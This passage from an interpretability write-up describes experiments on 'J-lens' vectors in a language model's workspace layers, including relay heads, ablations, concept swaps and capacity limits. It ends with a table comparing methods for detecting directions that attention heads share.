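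Some heads seem to specialise in passing J-space content from token to token. The researchers selected the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that transmit J-lens vectors most strongly and with the least confusion between them. Removing these heads changed the predicted next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads from the same layers. But when they inserted a concept into the model's activations, removing the selected heads reduced how often the model reported it from 54% to 9%. Removing random heads did not have this effect. In the table, such relay heads would have both read and write entries in many of the same columns.

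J describes how later layers respond to the residual stream, so J-lens vectors lean towards directions that those layers amplify. The finding that the next layer reads them strongly therefore partly reflects how the researchers chose them. The evidence on writing is more independent, because J doesn't depend on earlier layers. The output weights of neurons in those layers also favoured directions aligned with the J-space.

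The researchers also tested whether the model uses one representation for several tasks. For example, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When they swapped one country's J-lens components for another's, the answer changed to match the new country in 42 of 48 cases. The same edit worked partially for months, rarely for animals and in none of 48 cases for relations between numbers. A stronger edit often succeeded where the original failed. An explanation can therefore carry over well between questions about countries but much less well to arithmetic.

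The workspace also has limited capacity. Around 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at once across all the workspace layers. A table whose columns are J-lens vectors might cover much of the model's flexible reasoning, but it would leave out most of what the residual stream contains.

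Each layer has its own J-lens vectors because a word's representation can change between layers. If the direction for "France" changes, two heads in distant layers could both use it and still have quite different singular vectors. A search for near-identical vectors would then underestimate how much the heads share, and the table would need to link directions across layers.

### What each method would find

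| Method | If many heads share directions | If each pair of heads has its own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary trained on several layers | One entry covers many heads, and a joint dictionary needs far fewer active entries than separate ones | A joint dictionary needs about as many active entries as the separate ones combined |
| Feature interactions in attention | The same features explain the attention of many heads | Most features affect the attention of only one or two heads |
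| Decomposition of weight matrices | Subcomponents span several heads in a layer, and those of different layers have nearly parallel read directions | Subcomponents sit in single heads, and each write direction aligns with one later reader |
| J-lens vectors | Many heads and neurons connect strongly to the same vectors | Each vector connects strongly to only a few components |

These methods don't require a shared direction to be a singular vector, so they could find extensive sharing in a model whose singular vectors hardly match. Conversely, many heads could have the same constant direction as a singular vector, but a sparse dictionary might absorb it into a fixed offset and contain no shared feature for it.
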